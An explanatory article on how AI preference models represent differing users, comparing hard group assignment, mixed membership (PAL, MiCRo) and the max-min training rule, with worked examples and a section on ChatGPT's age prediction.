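# Hard group assignment versus mixed membership in modeling whose values an AI serves

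## What does it mean to model whose values an AI serves?

Hard group assignment and mixed membership are two ways to represent how people differ in what they want from an AI system. Hard assignment places each user in exactly one group and uses that group's preferences for everything. Mixed membership represents each user as a mix of several groups, with a share for each. A third option uses no groups and represents each user as a point in a continuous space, where users with similar preferences are close together.

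Designers face this choice because assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn what a good reply looks like from human judgments, and people judge differently. Some want blunt criticism of a draft, while others want encouragement first. People also differ on weightier subjects, such as religion, politics or how to raise a child. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes today's popular chatbots as speaking to everyone through one default personality. That personality still reflects somebody's preferences. Modelling whose values an AI serves means making explicit whose preferences it reflects. The designer does this by writing a function that takes a user, a request and two candidate replies, and returns the probability that this user would pick the first reply over the second.

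### How an assistant learns what people prefer

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that people usually find it easier to compare two replies than to score one out of ten, and that their comparisons tend to be more reliable. So developers mostly collect comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better one. They use many such picks to train a reward model, which scores a reply by how much a person, or people in general, would prefer it.

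The Bradley-Terry model connects the scores to the picks. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two replies, then

P(person picks a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Because the predictions depend only on the difference, adding ten points to every reply's score doesn't change them, and a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

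Training fits the scores to the picks. For each recorded comparison, the developer computes a penalty, log(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is the score of the chosen reply minus the score of the rejected one. The penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen reply scores 2 points higher and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. An optimiser adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty. The developer then trains the assistant itself to produce replies that score highly, with a second penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces this method from simple robotics and Atari games in 2017, through text summaries in 2020, to general chat and question answering in 2022.

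Someone's choice between two replies is fairly weak evidence of their values. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a learner who keeps asking for direct answers. A system that learns from those requests will give more of them, although hints might serve the learner's actual goal better. All three representations have this problem because they learn from the same kind of data.

### What a single score leaves out

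The usual practice is to train one pooled model on everyone's comparisons, with no information about who made them. Suppose 60 people in 100 favour a frank reply over a gentle one by +2, and the other 40 favour the gentle reply by the same margin. The group as a whole picks the frank reply about 58% of the time. The pooled model fits that figure with a lead of roughly +0.3 for frankness, which describes none of the 100 people. It would learn the same +0.3 from a population in which everyone favoured frankness by that small margin. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in general, the choice probabilities that best fit pooled data are the average of the subgroups' probabilities, weighted by each subgroup's share of the data.

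The next stage of training amplifies even a small lead of +0.3. An assistant trained to get a high score will favour frank replies for all 100 users, and if the developer optimises hard enough, the 40 who wanted gentle replies will rarely get them.

With more than two replies on offer, pooling also favours compromise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that a Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data and full flexibility ranks replies by their Borda score, a voting theory measure of how often people prefer a reply to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 45 people rank frank first, hedged second and gentle last, another 45 have the reverse order, and the remaining 10 put hedged first and split evenly on the rest. The hedged reply beats each rival by 55 to 45, so it gets the top score even though only 10 people wanted it most. That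 may be a good outcome for a public notice, but it is a poor one for a private assistant that could have given each person their first choice.

Pooling does have a sound rationale where people basically agree. If annotators share a standard and sometimes slip, their disagreements are errors, and averaging removes them. Halpern and colleagues accept that the method has worked well on tasks of that sort. The trouble is that the Bradley-Terry fit handles both cases identically. As *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out, it treats variation between users as noise around a ranking that everybody accepts. (Several papers, *MaxMin-RLHF* among them, prove that a single reward must fail some users when groups really differ.)

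### Three ways to represent a user

Each alternative to pooling keeps the Bradley-Terry rule and changes whose scores go into it.

Under hard assignment, the system has a few reward models, one per group, and uses the one for the user's group, so two users in the same group get identical predictions on every question.

Under mixed membership, the system learns a few prototypes, or typical sets of preferences, from data and gives each user non-negative membership weights that add up to one. In the simplest version, a user's score for a reply is the weighted average of the prototypes' scores. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) builds a system of this type. It learns the prototypes from all users' comparisons, so a new user needs to supply only enough comparisons to estimate a few weights.

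In a continuous space, the system gives each user an embedding, a list of numbers that need not be positive or sum to a fixed total, and the reward model takes that list as an extra input. Halpern and colleagues explain that training a separate model for each user would require far more data than one person provides, so these methods share most of the model across users and estimate only the short list separately for each user.

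If three prototypes are the corners of a triangle, hard assignment places each user at a corner, mixed membership places them anywhere inside the triangle, and an embedding places them anywhere on the plane, including points no blend of the prototypes could reach. Allowing users more possible positions generally means more data is needed to estimate where each one is. The approaches also overlap more than their names suggest. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a method called LoRe, which breaks users' rewards down into a few shared components, much as an embedding method might. But LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so it is effectively a mixed membership method.

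### Groups given in advance and groups found in data

How the groups are defined is a separate question from whether membership is hard or mixed, though people often confuse the two. A designer can start from labels such as age band, religion or nationality, which users state or the system infers, or can use an algorithm to find people who make similar choices and treat each cluster as a group. Either kind of group can be used with either kind of membership. For example, a dual national could have partial membership in two nationality groups, and a clustering algorithm could assign each person to exactly one cluster.

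Everybody knows what given groups refer to, so an outsider can check whether the system serves, say, older users badly. But these groups leave a lot out. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) observe in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that very fine groups may contain too few people to train on.

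Discovered groups, by contrast, follow people's actual choices, but nobody knows at first what they represent. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a group can predict comparisons well without corresponding to any stable value or community. It might simply collect people who like short replies. Before anyone gives a group a name like "traditionalists", Wu and Bodhwani would want evidence that it reappears when the analyst resamples the data, that it predicts answers to new questions, and that people confirm the label.

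### What "70% group A" can mean

All these kinds of systems produce statements like "this user is 70% group A". Such a statement can be any of at least three different claims, which call for different behaviour.

When a system divides a user's weight between groups A and B, the weights can express uncertainty about which single group the user is in. In that case, the user is wholly A or wholly B, and the system's evidence favours A. The weights can also mean that the user has some of A's preferences and some of B's, and the system may be quite sure of this. Statisticians made this distinction long before anyone applied it to chatbots. Erosheva and Fienberg (2011), in *Mixed Membership Models*, contrast "1/4 European and 3/4 Asian ancestry" with a 25% chance of being European and a 75% chance of being Asian. Heller, Williamson and Ghahramani (2008), in *Statistical Models for Partial Membership*,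 add that a DNA test could resolve the uncertainty but could not change the person's ancestry.

The same test works for preferences. Suppose group A favours frank replies by +2, group B favours gentle ones by +2, and a user who starts at "70% A" picks the frank reply in seven of ten comparisons. If the 70% is uncertainty about the user's group, each frank pick multiplies the odds on A by about 7.4 and each gentle pick divides them by the same factor, so the odds rise from 7 to 3 to around 7,000 to 1. The system is then practically certain that the user belongs to A and predicts frank picks 88% of the time, although the user has made them 70% of the time. If the 70% is a real share, the blended score is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−2) = +0.8, which predicts frank picks 69% of the time. This almost exactly matches the ten comparisons, and the figure stays close to 70% however many more arrive.

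The third possibility is a weight that changes with the topic. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) train a router, a small network that reads the prompt and sets the weight of each group's reward model for that prompt. Someone might be "70% A" on a question about code but not on a question about grief. Because the weight describes how someone responds to one kind of request, averaging it over all requests may give a number that is wrong for every kind.

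A figure of 70% can also be a proportion of a population, which doesn't describe any individual in it. Heller and colleagues illustrate the difference with a population that is 75% one ethnicity and 25% another. Everyone in it might have that mixed background, or three quarters of the people might belong entirely to one ethnicity and a quarter entirely to the other.

Population shares matter when the aim is one model for many people rather than a model steered to one user. Under distributional pluralism, a model should express an opinion 70% of the time if 70% of the population holds it. Success at one aim doesn't guarantee success at the other. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equal groups who choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model that assigns 20% to the first group and 80% to the second. Its overall rate of 50% matches the population, but it misrepresents both groups. *From Sycophantic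 Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) also stresses that each user sees only the replies to their own messages, never the overall pattern.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant adapts to one user using three prototypes. Prototype A scores a frank reply 2 points higher than a gentle one, prototype B scores it 2 points lower, and prototype C scores the two equally. The user likes frank replies about her work and gentle ones about her family. Her true weights on A, B and C are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for work questions and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) for family questions, and she asks about each equally often.

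At work, her score for frankness is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) + 0.1 × 0 = +1.0, so she picks the frank reply 73% of the time. On family questions, her score is 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) + 0.3 × 0 = −0.6, so she picks the frank reply 35% of the time. A system whose weights depend on the topic can reproduce both percentages.

A system with one fixed set of weights can at best use roughly her average weights, (0.45, 0.35, 0.2), which give +0.2 on either topic. Hard assignment puts her in group A, where her share is largest, and gives +2 on either topic.

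| Representation | Work: score for frank reply | Work: chance she picks it | Family: score for frank reply | Family: chance she picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-dependent weights (her true preferences) | +1.0 | 73% | −0.6 | 35% |
| Fixed average weights | +0.2 | 55% | +0.2 | 55% |
| Hard assignment to A | +2 | 88% | +2 | 88% |

Hard assignment is off by 15 percentage points on work questions and 53 on family questions. The fixed average is off by 18 and 20, so it predicts clearly better overall. But an assistant that always sends the higher-scoring reply would behave identically under both, giving her blunt advice even about her family, because scores of +2 and +0.2 both favour frankness.

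The assistant serves her well here more because her membership depends on topic than because it is fractional. Suppose the designer relaxed hard assignment and let her belong to A at work and to B at home. The scores would be +2 and −2, which are far too confident, so the system would predict that she picks the frank reply on family questions 12% of the time, not 35%. But the assistant would still send the reply she prefers on both topics. Fractional weights make the system more accurate about how strongly she feels, which matters when it has to trade frankness off against something else or decide whether to ask her first.

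The fixed weights do badly partly because the example holds the prototypes constant across topics. In one version of their system, Chen and colleagues keep each user's weights fixed but let the prototypes change with the prompt, so prototype A could favor frankness about work and gentleness about family. That would help this user only if her shifts resemble those of the prototypes she draws on. Shen and colleagues average the groups' choice probabilities instead of their scores, which would change the results slightly, from 73% to 69% on work questions and from 35% to 39% on family questions.

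Topic-dependent weights are guaranteed to do best in this comparison because the example supplies her true weights. A real system has to estimate them. With three prototypes, that means estimating two independent numbers for each topic, whereas fixed weights need only two in total and hard assignment needs only the name of a group. Whether the extra estimates are worthwhile depends on how much real people's preferences vary between topics and how many comparisons each person is willing to give.

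## How does assigning each user to a single group work?

When a designer already knows which group each user belongs to, hard assignment only requires training a reward model on each group's comparisons. When the groups are unknown, the problem is harder because the designer needs to know who is in a group to train its reward model, but needs the reward models to decide who is in each group. The standard solution is to start with a guess, then alternate between training the reward models and using them to reassign users.

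### Sorting users and refitting the models

Chakraborty and colleagues published a procedure for assigning each user to a single group in 2024. The designer fixes the number of groups and starts with one reward model per group. The models must differ at least slightly at the start, because identical models would fit every user equally well.

1. For each user, the system calculates how probable each reward model makes all of that user's choices taken together, and assigns the user to the model with the highest figure.
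2. It refits each reward model on the comparisons of the users now assigned to it.
3. It repeats both steps until the assignments settle.

The user from the previous section picked the frank reply in seven of ten comparisons. Model A favours frank replies by +2, and model B favours gentle ones by the same margin. Model A fits the user's choices far better, so the user is assigned to A. All ten comparisons, including the three gentle picks, then train only model A.

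Statisticians call this hard expectation-maximisation. Each round improves the overall fit or leaves it unchanged, so the procedure eventually settles, but after an unlucky start it can settle on a poor grouping. The soft version would instead split the user's comparisons between the models in proportion to the probability that the user belongs to each.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the procedure on annotators simulated by GPT-4. They built three pairs of groups with opposite preferences. In one pair, the first group chose replies that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the second chose replies that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The other pairs set concise replies against exhaustive ones, and friendly replies against unfriendly ones. Each test had 60 training users, 30 from each group. After four rounds, the procedure had sorted every user correctly.

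Groups built this way are about as easy to find as groups can be. All 30 members of a group followed the same one-sentence instruction, the two instructions pulled in opposite directions, and the researchers set the number of groups to two. Real people hold a preference to different degrees, many of them somewhere between the two extremes, and nobody knows in advance how many groups to look for. So the test shows that the procedure can recover distinct groups where they exist, but not that real users form such groups.

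### How badly a single reward fits a minority

The same simulated users show what happens without groups. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on the simple-versus-expert pair and varied the relative sizes of the two groups:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6 to 1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
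| 10 to 1 | 0.716 | 0.42 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so at 10 to 1 the model does worse than guessing for the minority. Most of the drop in the minority's score happens between equal sizes and 2 to 1. At equal sizes the model does better than guessing for both groups, which would be impossible if they had made opposite choices on the same pairs, so even these groups probably shared some tastes.

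The proof by Chakraborty and colleagues that a single reward must fail some users also puts a lower limit on the misfit. It assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of a reply's features. If φ* is the set of weights that best fits everyone's data and φᵤ is the set that fits group u, then

‖φ* − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε(1 − ηᵤ) / 4D

Here ηᵤ is the group's share of the data, D is an upper limit on the size of the features, and ε measures how distinctive the group is. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. The minimum misfit therefore grows as a group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

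The bound shows that a misfit exists, but it can be far below the misfit's actual size. Suppose 90% of the data comes from people who pick frank replies 88% of the time, and 10% from people who pick them 12% of the time. With a single feature, worth +1 for frank and −1 for gentle, the bound implies a misfit of at least 0.17 for the minority, but the actual misfit is 1.7. The bound is also uninformative for a group whose preferences lie between two others, because ε is then negative. A compromise reward may suit that group quite well.

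### Training one assistant by the max-min rule

Chakraborty and colleagues use the reward models, one per group, to train a single assistant for everyone. They follow the max-min rule, which is to choose the policy, or overall way of responding, that makes the worst-served group as well off as possible. At each training step, the developer scores the current assistant with every group's reward model, finds the group with the lowest score, and adjusts the assistant to suit that group better. Training still includes the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

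Suppose 90% of users score a frank reply at +1, a gentle one at −1 and a hedged one at +0.5, while the other 10% reverse the frank and gentle scores. Averaged over all users, the frank reply scores highest, at 0.8 against 0.5 for the hedged one. The max-min rule picks the hedged reply because it gives both groups +0.5, while the frank reply leaves the minority at −1. The rule would pick the same reply whatever the minority's size, even 1% of users.

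This calculation compares scores across groups, but the Bradley-Terry model gives no basis for doing so, because adding a constant to all of a group's scores doesn't change its predicted choices. If the designer adds 2 to every minority score in the example, the frank reply scores +1 for both groups and the max-min rule selects it instead, although nobody's preferences have changed. The designer therefore has to choose a common zero point before applying the rule, for example by measuring each group's gain over the starting model.

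In the experiments, the rule helped the minority with little or no harm to the majority. GPT-4 compared the trained assistants' replies with those of the starting model, Tulu2-7B, on 50 prompts. By the minority's standard, an assistant trained on a single reward from the 10-to-1 mix won 45% of comparisons, and the max-min assistant won 60%. The minority gained 10 and 11 percentage points in the other two pairs of groups. The majority also did slightly better, but with 50 prompts a difference of a few points could easily be chance. GPT-4 was both the simulated annotator and the judge, so the results show that the assistant's replies fit GPT-4's interpretation of the instructions, which may differ from what people with those tastes would want.

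If the reward models are accurate and training succeeds, no other policy would leave the worst-served group better off than the max-min rule does, but that group may still be poorly served if the groups' wishes conflict. In a smaller experiment with film reviews by Chakraborty and colleagues, one group wanted positive replies and the other wanted short ones, and a single reply can be both. But if one group wants replies that are easy for a child and another wants replies that only specialists can understand, no reply can satisfy both.

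### Training one model per group

The obvious way to avoid such compromises is to give each group its own assistant. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose this because it takes fewer resources than fine-tuning a language model for every user. Their method first learns a shared set of features from all users' comparisons. It then sorts users into clusters, fits a short list of weights on those features for each cluster, and trains one policy per cluster.

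The test of the clustered reward models on real people included only five, the annotators who had contributed most to a public dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. With two clusters and a Llama 3 model, the clustered rewards predicted held-out choices significantly better than a single reward did. But each annotator had supplied 5,373 training comparisons, far more than an ordinary user would, and a split of five people into two clusters is weak evidence of how a population divides.

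Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, study the more realistic case in which each person gives little feedback. Their method, PREC, is meant for devices such as powered exoskeletons. Users label short clips of movement as good or bad. PREC first learns general features of movement from everyone's clips, without using the labels. It then alternates between sorting users into groups and fitting each group's reward model.

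One could instead fit a model for each user and then cluster the results, but with 50 labels per person those models are unreliable. Kim and colleagues compared the approaches using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when users are close to their own group and far from the nearest other group. With two groups, PREC scored only slightly higher than the best alternative (0.64 to 0.62). With five groups, it scored twice as high (0.54 to 0.27), even though that alternative had access to the exact qualities the users cared about.

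PREC also softens hard assignment slightly during training. A reward model refitted on only two or three users may learn their quirks, which then distorts the next round of sorting. So PREC trains each group's model on that group's users at full weight and on all other users at 5% weight. Removing the 5% weight lowered the average score of the worst-off 30% of users from 0.48 to 0.36 in one simulated environment, and by much less in the other three.

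They argue for having only a few groups partly because of safety checks. US regulators require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for medical exoskeletons. A manufacturer can do this for three or five control policies but not for a separate one for every customer. The argument is strong for exoskeletons and probably weaker for chatbots. A chatbot developer could run a full set of safety tests on each of five models, but a chatbot's behaviour also depends heavily on what the user types, so the tests would cover a much smaller part of what users will encounter.

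The main experiments used 30 scripted users in each of four simulated environments, with 50 or 100 labels per user. Policies for three or five groups generally served users better than one shared policy or a policy per user, on average and for the worst-off 30%. But each scripted user weighed three qualities, such as steady posture and energy efficiency, with weights that added up to one, so the users' true preferences were a form of mixed membership rather than defined by a single group.

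Hard groups seem to have performed best mainly because data was scarce. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of labels per user in one environment, group policies did far better than both alternatives with 10 to 50 labels, but individual policies gave the highest average welfare with 500. Pooling similar people's feedback averages out their mistakes but also erases the real differences between them, and losing those differences matters more once each person has supplied enough data to train an individual policy. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested PREC on real people, so nobody knows how much data that takes outside simulation.

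### Choosing the number of groups

The same trade-off applies to choosing the number of groups, or clusters. Park and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far the clustered policies fall short of the best policy for each user, and two of its terms depend on the number of clusters. The first measures how much users' choices differ from those of their cluster, and it shrinks as clusters are added. The second reflects estimation error, which grows with more clusters because the same data must train more reward models. More comparisons per user reduce this second term, so they justify using more clusters.

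A designer can train systems with two, three, five or ten groups and see which best predicts comparisons held out of training. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but the best-performing number may be weak evidence about the population. If preferences vary smoothly, with no natural groups, finer divisions will keep improving predictions as long as there is enough data to fit them. A finding of five groups may then mean only that the dataset was large enough to support five. Kim and colleagues let whoever deploys the system choose the number, based on how many policies that organisation can validate, rather than looking for a true one.

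Using too few groups merges people who want different things, while using too many may divide similar people almost arbitrarily and leave each group with less data. Splitting or merging groups can also change which policy the max-min rule selects.

### Users whom a single group serves badly

Predictions are least stable for borderline users. If a user has picked the frank reply five times and the gentle reply five times, models A and B from the earlier example explain this record equally well, so the next choice determines which model the system uses. The system will then predict that the user chooses frank replies 88% of the time if that choice is frank, or 12% if it is gentle. Both figures are far from the user's actual rate of about half, and more data won't fix this as long as the system has only those two models.

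A minority inside a group is harder to notice. Suppose 95 of every 100 comparisons are about writing style and five are about religion. The sorting step then depends almost entirely on style, so it can put devout and secular users who like short replies into one group. If most of that group is secular, its reward model will learn secular preferences on religious questions, and the devout members will face the same problem as a minority under a single pooled reward. The max-min rule doesn't protect them, because it uses only the group's overall score.

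Assigning each user to a single group makes some problems easier to find. A company can publish error rates for each group, an auditor can test each group's model, and a user can learn which group they are in and object. How useful this transparency is depends on what happens after someone objects, and ChatGPT's age prediction is a working example.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

ChatGPT sorts its users into two groups, adults and people under 18. The law and the company define these groups in advance, so the system only has to infer who belongs to which. OpenAI began sorting users this way in January 2026, and since August it has placed them in ChatGPT for Teens if its system estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age between 13 and 17, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning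 Prompts* (2026) reported that the launch covered free and paid personal plans worldwide except in Australia, where it was due in September.

The teen version runs on the same underlying model with different settings. It restricts material such as graphic violence, romantic roleplay and extreme dieting advice, and it offers a study mode that gives hints instead of answers. By default, a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old get the same protections. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, lists the signals behind the age estimate, including general conversation topics, the times of day when someone uses ChatGPT and account age. The estimate can override the date of birth given at sign-up, and it can change later.

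OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) commits the company to "default to a safer experience" when it lacks confidence or information about someone's age. This is a reasonable way to turn an uncertain estimate into a yes-or-no decision when one error is worse than the other. If treating a minor as an adult were nine times as harmful as the reverse, the best policy would be to give the teen version to anyone with more than a 10% chance of being under 18. Many adults would then get the teen version too, as intended.

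Many minors still seem to reach the adult version, based on the available error data. The system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Sherwood News. The Decoder reported that about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so at that rate roughly 12 million minors would be in the adult version. Both figures date from before the August launch, and the system may have improved since.

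In a more recent test, however, no account ever switched to the teen version, even after testers told ChatGPT that they were 13 and it acknowledged this. The testers had registered the accounts as adults and used them over many days for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026. The test included too few accounts to estimate an error rate, but the result is hard to reconcile with a policy of caution whenever there is doubt.

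Age detection also puts some adults in the wrong group. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version who felt that proving their age would invade their privacy. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so misclassifying even 1% of adults would affect around nine million people.

Users can see their age category in their account settings. They can contest it through Persona, an outside identity-checking company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or, in some cases, both. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI stops running predictions on the account once the user has verified their age. In January, OpenAI promised that users wrongly placed in the teen version would always have a quick way to restore full access. According to the current help page, adults whom a new prediction has moved into the teen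 version can verify at any time, but for others the option depends on the account.

This appeals process works because a document can prove a user's age, and because everyone is either under 18 or not. No document can prove whether someone belongs to a cluster such as "people who prefer blunt replies", and a person may fit it only partly. If a user objects to being in that cluster, the only evidence either side can offer is more of the user's own choices. A fair appeal would probably have to let users correct the system's description of them directly, including by saying that they belong partly to another group.

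## How do mixed membership and mixture-of-experts models work?

Statisticians built mixed membership models for surveys, genetics and text long before anyone used them to train assistants. In mixture-of-experts models, which come from machine learning, several specialised models each produce an output, and a router sets how much each output counts. Such a model gives users mixed membership only if the router's weights describe the user, and often they describe the prompt instead.

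### One group per person or one per answer

Suppose a survey asks ten political questions. A typical liberal gives the liberal answer to each one 90% of the time, and a typical conservative gives it 10% of the time. An ordinary mixture model assumes that each person belongs to one hidden group and answers all ten questions as a member of it. In a grade-of-membership model, each person has a share in both groups and answers each question as a member of one of them, drawn at random according to those shares.

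*Multidimensional Profiles of Health Status*, which applies this model to the World Health Survey, uses two sets of numbers. One gives the chance λ that each "pure type" of respondent gives a particular answer. The other gives each person's weights g on the pure types. Together they yield

P(person i gives answer l to question j) = Σₖ gᵢₖ λₖⱼₗ

Under the ordinary mixture model, only about 0.15% of people would give exactly five liberal and five conservative answers, because that pattern is very unlikely for either type. The figure rises to about 25% under the grade-of-membership model for people with equal shares of both types.

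Gross and Manrique-Vallier (2012) used a mixed membership model in *A Mixed-Membership Approach to the Assessment of Political Ideology from Survey Responses* because many Americans are neither typical liberals nor typical conservatives, although those two types still help describe the structure of their answers. In the published version, they suggest that people may answer "as if drawing responses randomly from different perspectives".

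Topic models apply the same idea to text. In latent Dirichlet allocation, which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003, documents replace people and words replace answers. A probability distribution called the Dirichlet generates each document's shares in several topics, and each word comes from a topic drawn according to those shares. *Mixed membership analysis of high-throughput interaction studies* (2007) lists similar models for genetic data and measures of disability.

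*Mixed membership stochastic blockmodels* (2007) extends mixed membership to networks. An ordinary blockmodel puts each member of a network in one cluster, and two members' clusters determine how likely they are to be connected. The mixed version lets a member take different roles in different relationships, so someone could be a mentor to one colleague and a rival to another.

Classic applications used data in which people all answered the same questions. In one survey that *Dimension-Grouped Mixed Membership Models for Multivariate Categorical Data* reanalyses, 21,574 older Americans answered 16 questions about everyday tasks such as eating and dressing. An assistant's users, however, rarely judge the same pair of replies, so a preference model also has to predict how each prototype would judge replies that nobody has rated. Recent systems use neural networks to make these predictions.

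### PAL: users as blends of prototypes

PAL, the system by Chen and colleagues, builds on the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each person has an ideal point in a space of possible replies and tends to prefer whichever reply is closer to it. In the first version, PAL-A, a user's ideal point a is a weighted average of K prototype points:

a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

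The weights are the user's membership weights. A neural network f maps each reply, together with its prompt, into the space where PAL measures distance. The chance that the user picks reply x over reply y is then

P(x over y) = h(‖f(y) − f(a)‖² − ‖f(x) − f(a)‖²)

where h is an increasing function such as the logistic. The chance is above 50% when x is closer to the ideal point.

A user who blends two prototypes can have a favourite reply that is neither prototype's favourite. For example, replies might differ only in length, with short ones at 0, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 2, and the two prototypes might have ideal points of 0 and 2. A user with a half share in each has an ideal point of 1. If h is the logistic function, this user picks a medium reply over a short one 73% of the time, and over a long one equally often.

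PAL-B, the second version, replaces each fixed point with a function gₖ that takes the prompt and returns a direction in the space. A reply scores highly with a prototype if it lies in that direction, and the user's score is the weighted average of the prototypes' scores:

score(reply) = Σₖ wₖ ⟨f(reply), gₖ(prompt)⟩

Chen and colleagues recommend this version as the default. With two prototypes and a small network on top of an unchanged language model, PAL-B predicted 80% of choices in a test on summaries, and PAL-A predicted 53%. When they also trained the language model, the gap narrowed to 93% versus 90%.

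PAL's training adjusts the network, the prototypes and every user's weights together. A user's comparisons influence every prototype, more strongly where the user's weight is larger, whereas under hard assignment they train only one group's model.

### Fitting a new user's weights

For a new user, PAL keeps everything it has already learned fixed. It sets the user's own weights to random values, then adjusts them to fit the user's choices.

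If one prototype scores a frank reply at +2 and a second scores it at −2, a user with weight w on the first has a blended score of 4w − 2. If the user picks the frank reply in seven of ten comparisons, the best-fitting weight is 0.71. But with only ten comparisons, any weight from about a third to one would be reasonably consistent with the picks. A user who has made just two picks, both frank, gets a weight of one, which amounts to hard assignment based on very little evidence.

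A model with more prototypes needs more choices from each new user. For a simplified PAL-A with a linear network, Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the prediction error for new users. The part of the limit that comes from estimating a user's weights grows in proportion to √(K/m), where K is the number of prototypes and m is the number of choices the user supplies. Doubling K therefore takes about twice as many choices to keep that part the same. The benefit is that the requirement depends on K, which may be two or five, and not on the hundreds of dimensions a language model uses to represent text.

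PAL's best results for new users come from Reddit summary data relabelled so that 70% of the new users always preferred longer summaries and the rest always preferred shorter ones. Ten choices from each new user were plenty to find out which of these two opposite rules they followed. With those ten choices, PAL-B correctly predicted 91.6% of their other choices, almost as many as for users in the training data. A rival method that treats all new users alike predicted about 55%.

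An early version of PAL gained almost nothing from extra prototypes when tested on the annotators' real choices in the same dataset. Chen and colleagues report 59.3% accuracy with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. They attribute this to the data, because the summary project gave annotators strict criteria and kept only those who agreed with the researchers. This is plausible, since a model can't gain accuracy by representing disagreement that was filtered out of the data. But the result leaves open whether PAL can find differences subtler than preferences about length.

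### MiCRo: weights that depend on the prompt

MiCRo, by Shen and colleagues, starts from a theorem about what a single Bradley-Terry model must lose when people belong to different groups. Suppose there are K groups, each of which accounts for at least a share ρ of the choices on every prompt. Let p̄ₖ be the average probability, over pairs of replies to a prompt, that group k picks the first reply. Then for any reward function, however flexible, the average penalty per comparison is at least

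2ρK · E[Var(p̄₁, …, p̄_K)] + H

where E is an average over prompts and H is an entropy term for the randomness in the data. More data cannot reduce this minimum, which is why Shen and colleagues call it irreducible.

Suppose two groups of equal size choose between the same two replies, with the frank one always listed first. One group picks the frank reply 88% of the time and the other 12%. The variance of these probabilities across the groups is 0.145, so the theorem's first term is 0.29. A single model's best prediction is 50%, which gives a penalty of 0.69, while a model that knew each person's group would have an average penalty of 0.37. The actual loss from using a single model is therefore 0.33, and the theorem's first term accounts for 0.29 of it.

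The bound can also fail to detect any of the loss. If half the pairs list the frank reply first and half list the gentle one first, each group picks the first reply 50% of the time. The variance is then zero, even though the groups disagree about every pair.

Using several reward models doesn't remove the loss by itself either. In this example, a mixture with no information about who is choosing must also predict 50%. It needs some evidence of which group's preferences apply, and MiCRo uses the text as that evidence.

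MiCRo works in two stages. In the first, it trains K reward heads, which are small scoring layers on top of one shared reward model, along with the router that weights them for each prompt. The training data contains prompts, chosen replies and rejected replies, with no record of who chose. The predicted probability is the weighted average of the heads' probabilities:

P(a over b | prompt) = Σₖ wₖ(prompt) · σ(rₖ(a) − rₖ(b))

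where σ is the logistic function and rₖ is the score from head k.

In the second stage, MiCRo keeps the heads fixed and retrains the router on a few comparisons that come with extra context, such as an instruction to favour clarity. A method called Hedge multiplies each head's weight by e^(−loss/τ), then rescales the weights to add up to one. The loss is the head's penalty on that comparison, and the temperature τ controls how fast the weights move. For example, if two heads start with equal weights and gave the reply the person picked probabilities of 88% and 12%, their new weights are 0.88 and 0.12 at τ = 1, but only 0.60 and 0.40 at τ = 5. The router then learns to produce these new weights from the prompt and context.

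At τ = 1, this is Bayes' rule for inferring which head produced the choice, so a single update expresses uncertainty about one hidden group. But the router averages over many choices made in similar contexts, so its weights can settle at the share of those choices that each head explains.

Shen and colleagues tested MiCRo on two datasets in which replies have separate ratings for qualities such as clarity, humour or verbosity. They turned the ratings into comparisons and gave the router 50 examples with context for each quality.

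| Model | Accuracy on HelpSteer2 | Accuracy on RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Several heads with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| MiCRo | 78.3% | 82.2% |

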